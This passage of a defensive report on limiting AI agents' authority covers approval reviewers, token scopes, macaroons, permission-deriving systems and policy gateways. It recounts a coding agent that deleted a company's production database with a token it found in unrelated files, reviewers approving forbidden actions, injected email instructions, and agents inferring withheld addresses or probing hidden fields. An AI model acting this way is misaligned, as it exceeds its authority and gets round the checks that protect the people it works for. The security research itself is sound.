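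Across the three products, the reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the answer key marked as forbidden. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so most of these failures were not simple errors of judgement. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

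| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Each reviewer judged actions that its own agent had proposed, so the table does not rank the reviewers. Adding one sentence reduced both kinds of error, but switching to a stronger model did not have the same effect. Codex's reviewer approved 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a more capable one. Claude Code's reviewer approved far fewer forbidden actions with a stronger model, but only because that model declined to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block.

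Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Without them, the agent and its reviewer had lacked the same information, so the reviewer could not correct the agent. The stated limits came directly from the answer key, and real users will write less complete ones.

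Clear limits did not remove every error. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 30 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating, but still approved 16 of them. Its explanations often mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A company would want a lack of authorisation alone to be enough to refuse a payment.

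### People compared with automated reviewers

Automated review caught far more of the clearly dangerous commands than people did, and it did not get worse as the session went on. The fifteen models that Kodathala and colleagues tested as approvers also did very well, but only when they had an accurate display instead of the agent's description.

Automated reviewers are not perfectly consistent. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 forbidden actions three times, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent that tries again after a refusal may therefore get a forbidden action approved. Both companies limit this risk by stopping the agent after repeated refusals.

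At the 33 seconds per decision that volunteers needed with the linked account, a person would take more than six and a half hours to review the 720 requests in OpenAI's example. Few people would do this carefully, so without automated review, users would often approve requests without reading them or turn the prompts off.

An automated reviewer's main weakness is that it may miss the same problems as the agent, because it works from much of the same text and may come from the same company. Withholding the agent's explanations and tool results makes the reviewer harder to deceive, but can also hide facts it needs. For example, if an agent cancels a job by its number, the only evidence of who owns the job may be in an earlier tool result. A person may know things that neither model could find in the text, such as that a supplier really has changed banks.

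People do not always use that advantage. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with only three of the 11 necessary ones. The participants then approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked those ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions. Adding a person who can overrule an automated reviewer with a tap can therefore make the system less safe.

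Accountability is a better reason to involve a person. When a classifier approves a payment, the company has a log entry but nobody who accepted responsibility for sending the money. An owner who signs the approval with a passkey cannot easily deny having agreed. But holding the owner responsible is fair only if the screen gave them the facts and they had time to read it. If they sign after 50 routine prompts, the company knows who to blame, but the payment is no safer.

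### Which requests a person should receive

A company should not ask the owner about anything it has already decided. If the invoice assistant must never send raw invoice data outside the company, the system should block the transfer, because an approval request would only give a hijacked agent a chance to get approval. Where a complete ban would block useful work, a narrower rule may still settle most cases. Yan suggests, for example, allowing messages to a recipient the user has repeatedly approved and still asking about new ones. The user should explicitly confirm such a rule, since Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a real preference.

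Automated review suits frequent, easily reversed actions, provided that someone has written down the limits. Requests that would be hard to undo and that depend on something only a person can find out should go to the owner. For example, if a request would change a supplier's bank details, the owner can call the supplier on a number the company already had, which is a much better check than judging whether the new account number looks right.

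None of the studies establishes a safe number of requests. Suppose the company receives 40 invoices a month, and 37 match a known supplier, account and order. Asking the owner about all 40 would take about 22 minutes at 33 seconds each, and the owner would learn that requests are nearly always fine. Asking about only the other three would take under two minutes and leave time for a phone call. The system also needs a limit on repeated requests, although even with such limits a hijacked agent still got a request approved by ASU's simulated approver about half the time.

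The request should include the exact action, the owner's original restriction and any earlier step that affects what the action does. It should also include the reason for the request, such as an account number that differs from the one on file, and whether the company could get the money back. These details make each request take longer to read, which is acceptable for three requests but not for 40.

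The owner also needs a way to refuse more than a single call. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusal. A useful screen would let the owner either refuse a single payment or forbid all payments to that supplier until further notice.

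In a larger company, it also matters who approves requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing someone who has the expertise to judge the request and does not benefit from its approval. A manager whose project stops until a supplier gets paid is therefore a poor choice to approve the payment. The paper also recommends moving people between tasks so that nobody reviews an agent's requests for too long, and Yu and colleagues suggest something similar for code review.

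The company can test its own approvers using Anthropic's method. From time to time, it could send an approver a fake request to pay an altered account number, set up so that no money can move, and record the answer. If the approver keeps approving these requests, the company should stop counting that approval as a safeguard when it decides how much the assistant may spend.

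## Limiting what an agent's token can do

When an approver or an automated reviewer misses a bad request, the harm depends on what the agent's tokens permit. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database without asking anyone, using a token the company had created to manage web domains.

### A domain token that could delete a database

PocketOS makes reservation software, mainly for car rental companies, and ran it on the cloud hosting service Railway. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a private area for testing code, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had told it to delete anything. It searched unrelated files until it found a Railway token, then used the token to delete the volume that held the production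 database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April.

In *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database*, Leib (2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours. PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that the company had created the token to add and remove custom domains and had "no idea" it could also delete volumes. The backups also seemed to be gone, and the latest copy PocketOS could recover on its own was three months old.

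Railway restored the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

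Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the same delay for the API, and Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. With these delays, PocketOS itself could have reversed the deletion, but they do not change what any token permits.

### Which narrower token would have prevented the loss

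Railway's *Public API* describes three types of token that users can create in the dashboard, and a fourth that apps obtain through OAuth. The agent had found an account token, the broadest type.

| Token | What it reaches | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access | No |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Only if the database was in another workspace |
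| Project token for staging | One staging environment | Yes, but it could not manage production domains |
| Project token for production | One production environment | No, if the database was in that environment |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects the user selects, at viewer, member or admin level | Depends on the selection and the level |

The account, workspace and project tokens reach different resources but permit the same operations. The Daily WTF tested a project token and found that even this type can do anything within its environment. If PocketOS was managing domains for its production services, as seems likely, a project token that could manage those domains could also have deleted the production database.

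A Railway project token would have protected PocketOS's other environments, but none of the three token types in the dashboard could permit only domain changes. A token limited to that operation would have prevented the deletion in any environment. Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" but that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious is therefore only partly true. Some services let users limit both the operations a token permits and the projects it can reach. Appwrite's *Scopes* explains that each scope names an action, such as reading databases, and that the user separately chooses the projects where it applies.

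Railway's OAuth levels come closer to limiting operations. However, Railway advises coding agents on a user's machine to use its command-line program, and the source code for version 5.6.1 shows that the program requests admin access to workspaces and projects. Railway's hosted MCP server gives agents narrower access, with short-lived tokens, projects that the user selects and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse one of those tools, although Abdelwahab claims that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

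A company should also check whether the limits it places on people apply to its tokens. Railway's access groups can hide projects from some members of a workspace, but turning them on does not change what a workspace token can reach, according to Railway's *access groups* page.

### Seven ways to limit a token

Operations and resources are two of the seven main ways to limit a token.

| What the token limits | Example for the invoice assistant | OAuth mechanism |
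|---|---|---|
| Operation | Make payments, but not change account settings | Scopes |
| Resource | Use one of the company's bank accounts | Scopes, often with a choice on the consent screen |
| Argument values | Pay only certain accounts and amounts | Rich Authorization Requests |
| Audience | Work only at the bank's payment service | Resource indicators (RFC 8707) |
| Lifetime | Expire at the end of the day | Expiry times and revocation |
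| Holder | Work only for the assistant's host | Sender constraint, such as DPoP (RFC 9449) |
| Right to delegate | Pass on read access but not payments | Token exchange (RFC 8693) |

**Scopes** are short labels, such as "payments" or "read mail", that each service defines for itself, so a scope can be only as narrow as the service makes it. A program asks for the scopes it wants, and the user approves them, usually on a consent screen. An *authorisation server* then issues a token for those scopes, and the API checks them on each call.

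**Resource indicators** limit where a token works. When the assistant's host requests a token, it names the service the token is for. The authorisation server writes that name into the token as its *audience*, and other services should refuse the token. Without this limit, an attacker who had taken over the accounting service could try a token the assistant sent there at the bank. In the standard's name, "resource" means a whole service, not a single account or file.

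A token's **lifetime** matters most when the token has been forgotten. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, so an old one in an unrelated file would have been useless to the agent at PocketOS. But expiry gives little protection if the agent can also find a refresh token.

**Sender constraint** limits who can use a token. An ordinary *bearer token* works for whoever presents it. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the host creates a cryptographic key pair and proves that it holds the private key when it requests a token. The authorisation server ties the token to the public key. For every API call, the host then signs a proof that covers the type of request, its address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The API checks the signature before it accepts the call.

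A thief who copies only the token cannot produce these proofs. DPoP helps less against the agent itself, because a hijacked host can sign calls with its own key. It might not have saved PocketOS's database either, since an agent searching the machine could have found a key file next to the token. The proof also does not cover the request body, so it does not protect a payment's amount or payee.

**Token exchange** lets a program trade one token for another. Suppose the invoice assistant delegates reading invoices to a *sub-agent*, a second agent that handles part of the task. The host sends its own token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one that permits only reading mail. The new token can name both the company and the sub-agent acting for it. The original token can also limit who may act for the company. The standard does not require the new token to permit less than the original,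 so the authorisation server has to enforce this.

A service should also prevent a short-lived token from creating a longer-lived one. In *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation*, a thread on Railway's forum, the company's support bot explains that apps cannot use OAuth tokens to create project tokens. A project token would keep working after the user had revoked the app's access.

### Macaroons and sub-agents

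Each token exchange needs a call to the authorisation server. *Macaroons*, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens whose permissions the holder can narrow without calling the server, but cannot widen. The holder narrows them by adding *caveats*, conditions that must all be true when someone uses the token.

The bank starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier *id*. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and some text into a signature that nobody can compute without the key. Each caveat then produces a new signature from the previous one:

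*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "payee is a known supplier")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "amount is at most €5,000")

Suppose the host holds a macaroon with the first caveat and the signature *s*₁. The host adds the second caveat, computes *s*₂ and gives a sub-agent the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₁. The sub-agent can add another caveat in the same way. It cannot remove the €5,000 limit, because that would require *s*₁, which it cannot compute from *s*₂. When the sub-agent presents the macaroon, the bank recomputes the whole chain from *k*, compares the last signature and checks every caveat.

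A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the host could add a caveat requiring confirmation from the owner's approval service. But macaroons are normally bearer tokens, so a thief can use a copy within its limits. An agent that gives a sub-agent a narrower macaroon can also keep using the wider one, so the narrowing protects the company only from the sub-agent.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formal rule for delegation. A scope *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*) lists the permitted resources *R*, types of action *A* and classes of data *D*, together with the combinations of actions that it forbids, *X*. When an agent with scope *S*₁ delegates to a sub-agent with scope *S*₂, the sub-agent receives:

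*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The sub-agent can use only what both scopes permit, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. If the assistant may not combine reading raw invoices with sending files outside the company, neither may any sub-agent. How precise these rules can be depends on how finely the system classifies actions. If "send" covers both an email to a colleague and a transfer to an auditor, a rule cannot allow one and block the other.

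Real scopes are often harder to compare than lists. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that narrowing delegated authority requires a way to tell which of two scopes is narrower, and that this depends on the service. Revocation is also harder when several agents share a sub-agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, which lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid.

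*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains the main agent to decide how much authority each sub-agent needs. In one case study, the agent had to judge a disputed land boundary from satellite images, survey data and legal documents, and gave each part of the task to a different sub-agent. The trained model gave the sub-agents access to fewer tools and files than the untrained model, and still completed the task. This training is useful for proposing permissions, but a hijacked main agent could propose broad ones, so other software should limit what it can grant.

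### A broad and a narrow token for the invoice assistant

The invoice assistant's original bank token, in simplified form, might contain this:

```json
{
  "customer": "(the company)",
  "scope": "payments",
  "expires": "never"
}
```

A narrow token for the same job could use all seven limits:

```json
{
  "customer": "(the company)",
  "audience": "the bank's payment service",
  "expires": "Monday, 18:00",
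  "holder_key": "(fingerprint of the host's public key)",
  "may_delegate": false,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "supplier_payment",
      "from_account": "(the company's payments account)",
      "payee_accounts": ["(supplier A)", "(supplier B)"],
      "max_amount": "5000.00",
      "currency": "EUR"
    }
  ]
}
```

| What someone tries to do | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
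| Pay supplier A's €4,800 invoice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay €4,800 to a stranger | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay supplier A €48,000 because of a misplaced decimal point | Allowed | Refused |
| Use a copied token on another machine | Allowed | Refused without the host's private key |
| Use the token on Tuesday | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay supplier A twice for the same invoice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay supplier A for goods that never arrived | Allowed | Allowed |

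The narrow token works only if the bank supports these limits, and many banks do not. The mail and accounting tokens are easier to limit, because ordinary read-only scopes would stop the assistant from sending mail or editing records. A read-only mail scope would still let the assistant read the whole mailbox, so the company could have suppliers send invoices to a separate address.

One token can also widen what another permits. If the bank's list of payees came from the accounting system and the assistant could still edit supplier records, a hijacked assistant could add a stranger to the list. A bank token restricted to listed payees would then permit a payment to that stranger.

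### When the task is not known in advance

The company can write this token because it knows the job in advance. Limiting a general assistant is much harder. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attributes the difficulty to tasks given in everyday language, tools the agent chooses as it works, and steps that cross several systems. A useful agent therefore needs permissions that can change during the task.

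Developers can grant everything the agent might need, which creates broad tokens like the one at PocketOS, or ask the user each time it needs more, which produces many prompts that people tend to approve. Researchers have tried to avoid both problems by working out the permissions automatically from the task.

### Finding the smallest set of scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) present *MiniScope*, a program that sits between an agent and the services it calls. The agent plans which API methods to call for a user's request. MiniScope works out which OAuth scopes the plan needs and asks the user to approve any that are missing. It holds the user's real credentials and blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

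The calculation is harder than it sounds because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorise 24 of the 37 API methods. MiniScope ranks one scope above another if it permits all the same methods and more. It then chooses the scopes with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and the chosen scopes must cover every call in the plan. By default, a scope's cost is the number of methods it permits.

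Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's solver with asking a language model to choose the scopes, using synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. Three proprietary models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the optimal answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models in 20–34%. Newer models would probably do better, but the solver always finds an optimal answer and added only 1–6% to the running time.

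The same method revealed six cases in which ChatGPT's or Claude's connectors requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had permission to use 50 API methods but needed only 32. It could modify and delete email, although its interface advertised only reading. These figures are from 2025, so the companies may have changed the connectors since.

The "smallest" set is smallest only by MiniScope's measure, which counts the methods each scope permits. A scope that can only delete files therefore ranks as smaller than one that offers ten ways to read them, although developers can change the weights. MiniScope also ignores differences in resources, and treats reading public calendar events and reading the user's own events as equivalent because both scopes permit the same methods. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do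 not discuss whether there is only one smallest set. Two sets could tie for smallest while exposing quite different data.

MiniScope still depends on the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

### Matching scopes to the task

MiniScope checks permissions against the agent's plan, but the plan may not match what the user asked for. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks permissions against the user's words. A trusted program records the request before the agent receives it and sends a copy to the authorisation server. When the agent asks for access to a tool, a language model at the server decides whether the task needs that tool.

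El Helou and colleagues generated tasks that needed one, two or three tools, then simulated appropriate and inappropriate requests. The inappropriate requests were for tools the task didn't need, mostly from the same MCP server as the right tool. They used GPT-4o as the judge.

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools refused |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 1% |
| Two | 86% | 18% |
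| Three | 72% | 43% |

An agent may fail if it lacks any one of the tools it needs, so the risk from wrongful denials grows with the number of tools a task requires. The judge denied at least one needed tool in 78% of three-tool tasks, close to the rate of about 81% that independent errors would produce (1 − 0.57³). The tasks often implied a tool without naming it. On a public dataset whose tasks described their steps more explicitly, the judge refused only 14% of the tools that three-tool tasks needed.

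The judge also accepted some inappropriate requests. If the tests contained equal numbers of appropriate and inappropriate requests, the published scores imply that it accepted about 7% of the inappropriate ones for one-tool tasks and 13% for three-tool tasks. On the public dataset, the rate was around 20%. An attacker would probably succeed more often, because the simulation picked the unneeded tools at random and an attacker would pick ones that seemed relevant.

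A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o. However, even a perfect judge would not protect the invoice assistant from a redirected payment, because the task needs the payment tool, and the judge considers the tool's name and description, not the account number in the call.

### Deriving the exact payment from the task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also derives permissions from the user's words, but these permissions cover the arguments passed to a tool as well as the tool itself. They argue that services cannot solve the problem by defining ever finer scopes, because a payment can have countless combinations of amount and payee, and some amounts depend on information that isn't available when the user approves the task.

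Their system, PAuth, can handle a request such as "if my credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my bank account". It works like this:

1. The user signs the request, so the agent cannot change it, and the agent's software sends it to the card company and the bank.
2. A language model at the bank translates the request into simple code. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the payment, which Sharma and colleagues call a *slice*. Here the slice permits a payment to the card company of a quarter of the balance, if the balance is over $1,000.
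3. The agent asks the card company for the balance. The company returns $1,200 in a signed *envelope*, which records the value and where it came from.
4. The agent sends the bank a payment call with the envelope. The bank checks the signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, and calculates that the payment should be $300.

If the agent tries to pay $301, or to send $300 to anyone else, the bank asks the user. The bank doesn't have to trust the agent's arithmetic or its report of the balance.

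Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls, which means the user has to decide whether to allow them. It let 71 of the original tasks run without interruption. The other 29 were vague or referred to information elsewhere, such as instructions in a file. After the researchers added the missing details to these tasks, all 100 ran. The average cost of translating a task ranged from $0.002 to $0.038, depending on the model.

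These results are excellent for well-specified tasks, but they are weaker evidence about everyday requests because the researchers had clarified the unclear ones themselves. The experiment tested calls that the task did not imply, so it did not cover an attacker who influences the task before the user signs it. PAuth depends on users reviewing every task carefully, and the studies of approvers give little reason to expect that they will.

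PAuth also requires each service to run a language model and see the text of the user's request. A service that does not support PAuth gets no protection unless a trusted intermediary does the checking.

### A manipulated task produces the wrong permissions

All three methods can grant exactly the permissions a task needs and still help an attacker who has changed the task.

MiniScope is the most exposed to injected instructions, because it works out permissions from the agent's plan. Zhu and colleagues describe an email that tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly determines that this needs permission to delete mail, so it requests full access to Gmail. The user then has to notice that answering an email doesn't require that access.

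El Helou and colleagues' system records the request before the agent reads anything else, so a later injection cannot change the record. But if the request comes from another agent that has already read a malicious invoice, the recorded task could include the attacker's instruction, and the judge would treat the matching permissions as appropriate.

With PAuth, the problem would arise when the owner asks the invoice assistant to pay this week's invoices. The amounts and account numbers are in email attachments, so the bank cannot derive them from the request. The assistant could rewrite the task to include them, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, with the additions highlighted for the owner to confirm. If the owner signs a task that includes an attacker's account number, the bank will authorise that payment. A safer request would tell the assistant to use the account on file for each supplier.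 The accounting system could then provide the number in a signed envelope, as long as the assistant cannot edit the record.

Another protection is to limit the agent's authority before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts the authority a task will need without access to project files or tool results. The host makes the prediction a fixed limit for the whole task, and sub-agents can receive only authority within it. This approach risks more wrongful denials because the prediction may omit authority the agent later needs.

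The invoice assistant's permissions can be limited to a list of known suppliers. A method such as PAuth could then narrow those permissions further for each task, but no invoice or rewritten request could extend them to a stranger's account.

### Misuse of authority the task needs

Suppose an attacker takes over supplier A's mailbox and sends the company a €4,800 invoice for goods it never ordered. The narrow token permits the payment because the payee, amount and time are all within its limits. If the attacker can collect money from supplier A's account, the company may lose the money. The token also does not limit the number of payments or their total.

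Email has a similar problem. An agent that answers customers needs permission to send messages outside the company, and an injection could lead it to put confidential information in a reply. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope does not prevent misuse within a scope that the user has granted. PAuth can prevent some of this misuse because it checks a call's arguments, but only when the task determines what those arguments should be, and a task such as "Answer this customer" does not determine the text of the reply.

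The IETF's draft *OAuth Mission* (July 2026), which links tokens to an approved task, describes short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens as sufficient for low-risk work. It warns that they do not provide a check on each action, and that an agent taking consequential actions on its own needs a second layer of enforcement while it runs.

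## Checking every call at a gateway

Every token from Railway's dashboard that could change domains could also delete databases, and many banks cannot restrict a token to listed payees. A company that depends on such a service can keep the broad token on a gateway between the agent and the service that checks each call against the company's own rules. The filter in Uppala's experiment removed whole tools from the agent's list, but a gateway can also check a call's arguments. It can therefore let the agent use the payment tool but refuse a payment to an unlisted payee.

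A gateway can also limit what a service returns. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, give the example of an agent that has to summarise the issues in one engineering project but uses a credential that can read many. A person with the same access would normally open only the records they needed, but an agent can read every record the credential allows, and any secrets or malicious instructions in the records it reads go straight into the model's context.

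Employees of the software company Redpanda Data designed the gateway Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which dates from August 2026, and released a simplified version of the company's production system. "Out-of-band" here means that the rules are outside the agent's reach, whether or not a person has to approve anything.

### One call through the gateway

Suppose the invoice assistant looks up a supplier. OBPE handles the call in five stages:

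1. The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to the call. The model does not write this part, so the assistant cannot pose as another agent with looser rules.
2. A *connector*, which is a translator for one particular service, turns the call into an operation, a resource and a set of fields that rules can refer to. Here the operation is "read" and the resource is the supplier records.
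3. The gateway denies, defers or permits the call. It denies anything that no rule permits. A deferred call waits at the gateway for an outside decision, such as the owner's approval on a phone, and expires if none arrives.
4. The gateway can narrow a permitted request before sending it on, for example by limiting it to active suppliers or to 20 records.
5. When the response arrives, the gateway removes any records the agent may not have, then any forbidden fields, and then masks sensitive text such as passwords. Only the result reaches the model.

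Narrowing a call to fit the allowed limits works better for reading data than for making payments. If the assistant asks to pay €48,000 and the limit is €5,000, the gateway should refuse the call, because lowering the amount would underpay a genuine invoice. OBPE lowers a number or drops a field only where the connector marks that change as safe.

Filtering can also mislead the agent. If the gateway hides some suppliers without flagging the omission, an assistant that adds up what the company owes will report too small a total.

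### A ceiling that agent policy can only lower

OBPE has two levels of rules. The person responsible for the data writes an *owner policy*, which sets the most that any agent may do. Whoever sets up a particular agent can add an *agent policy*, which can only take permissions away. In a larger company, the finance director might write the first and an employee in accounts the second.

OBPE writes its rules in Cedar, an existing language for access control. In simplified form, the two policies for the invoice assistant might look like this:

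```text
OWNER POLICY (every agent)
  pay             permit if the payee is on the supplier list
                  defer  if the amount is over €5,000
  read suppliers  permit
                  return name, bank account, tax number

AGENT POLICY (invoice assistant)
  pay             deny if the amount is over €20,000
  read suppliers  return name, bank account
                  return at most 20 records
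```

| The assistant's call | Owner policy alone | Both policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pay supplier A €4,800 | Permit | Permit |
| Pay supplier A €7,500 | Defer | Defer |
| Pay supplier A €48,000 | Defer | Deny |
| Pay a stranger €4,800 | Deny | Deny |
| Read all supplier records | All records, with tax numbers | 20 records, without tax numbers |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Deny | Deny |

The gateway combines the two policies by taking the stricter result at each stage. With the decisions ranked deny < defer < permit, and with *F* as the set of fields an agent may receive:

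decision = min(owner decision, agent decision)

record limit = min(owner limit, agent limit)

fields = *F*(owner) ∩ *F*(agent)

If the employee adds a rule that permits payments to anyone, the table stays the same, because only the owner policy can make a call eligible. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under conditions such as correct connectors, an agent policy cannot widen the owner's grant and the order of the rules makes no difference. The proof does not cover adding a "permit" rule to the owner policy, which can widen the grant.

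### What the gateway prevented and what it cost

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE on mock versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles IT requests. They ran 71 tasks three times each under 17 combinations of model and safeguards, for 3,621 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

A trial was a security failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through. Another model judged whether the agent had fulfilled the task, even if the task asked for something forbidden. A trial counted as *safe and useful* if it completed the permitted work without a security failure and without revealing a protected fact through paraphrase. The table gives the rates across all four models.

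| Outcome | No data rules | Six rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

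The prompt rules made the agents reveal less in their answers but did little to keep protected data from reaching the agents. In a separate test with Sonnet, a second model reviewed what the agent wrote, but security failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials because the reviewer saw the text only after the tools had returned their data. Auto mode's classifier avoids part of this problem by checking calls before they run.

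The gateway reduced the number of fulfilled tasks from 79.1 to 60.9 but increased the number that were also safe and useful from 22.0 to 58.9, because most of what the agents did with the prompt rules alone was unsafe. The share of fulfilled tasks that were safe and useful rose from about 28% to about 97%.

Much of the fall in fulfilment was intentional. The rules required the gateway to deny ten tasks and defer two, and agents behind the gateway fulfilled none of these twelve, which could account for up to 17 of the 18 percentage points lost. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the gateway narrowed a request or response, and 90.0% of the five in which it changed nothing. Five tasks are too few to show how often a gateway would interfere with ordinary work.

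Safe and useful completion rose by 36.9 points in the table, but by 21.8 points (95% interval 9.5 to 35.2) in the main estimate, which gives each of the 35 scenarios equal weight. The weighting matters because the largest scenario supplied twelve tasks, while 23 scenarios supplied one each. With equal weighting, security failures fell by 41.2 points instead of 57.4. A second judge put the rise in safe and useful completion at 19.1 points.

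When the gateway only refused calls and filtered out whole records, 46.7% of trials with Sonnet were free of security failures. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, masking whole fields and restricting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking secrets inside ordinary text raised it to 100%. A company that uses a gateway only to allow or block calls should therefore expect much less protection for the data its agents read.

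Millstone and colleagues prepared both the tasks and the rules, so the near-zero failure rate shows what a gateway can do when its rules fit the data well. A company's first policy would probably do worse.

### What an agent can still work out

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gateway, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that the gateway had withheld from it. The agent had worked out the address from a visible name and the usual format of the organisation's addresses. In some of these trials, the agent wrote the address while explaining why it would not disclose it.

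In another trial, the gateway hid the email field but still let the agent search by it. The agent searched for parts of addresses and reported how many records matched, which revealed facts about the hidden values. The experiment's automatic check recorded no failure because no exact value appeared. Researchers had already shown in the 1970s that combining permitted counts from a statistical database could reveal a protected fact.

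If the company hides suppliers' tax numbers from the invoice assistant, it should therefore also stop the assistant from searching by tax number. The gateway may still need to use hidden fields in its own rules, for example to return only one team's records. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding counts, refusing searches that match very few records, or limiting the number of searches, but they tested none of these.

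### Keeping the credential away from the agent

The agent at PocketOS could delete the production database because it found a token in a file. *Credential custody* prevents this by keeping the secret on the gateway, as Agent Step-Up does with the bank credential. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, July 2026) describes a gateway that does this with a *credential broker*. The agent's call contains a placeholder that names the secret it needs. The gateway checks the call and, if the rules allow it, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the call to the service. The token never reaches the agent's machine, so a hijacked agent cannot copy it or use it elsewhere.

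For this to work, the gateway has to make the call itself. By default, aiAuthZ only returns "allow" or "deny" and the agent's host makes the call, so the host still needs the credential. The company must turn on forwarding and remove any old copies of the token from the agent's machine.

Keeping the token at the gateway does not limit what the agent can do through the gateway. If the rules permit payments to anyone, a hijacked assistant can send the company's money to a stranger without seeing the token. The company should still get the narrowest token the bank offers, because it limits the loss if a gateway rule is wrong.

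### Checking who sent each message

When several people use the same agent, the gateway must determine whose permissions apply. Suppose a warehouse worker tells the invoice assistant that the owner has approved a payment. The model may treat this as true, but aiAuthZ identifies the sender from a signature, regardless of what the message says.

Each user has a secret key, which their software uses to compute an HMAC signature for every message. The signature covers the user and session identifiers, a hash of the message, a random value and the time. The gateway rejects a message if the signature is wrong, the time is off by more than five minutes (the default setting), or the random value repeats an earlier one. Each tool call must refer to the latest verified message in the session, and the gateway applies the permissions of the person who sent that message, so a call that refers to the worker's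 message gets only the worker's permissions.

Kodathala compared this design with simpler ones on nine cases from the *Agents of Chaos* red-team study. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked arguments but not user identity blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as a person allowed to use a tool. A gateway that cannot tell the two people apart must either let both use the tool or block both.

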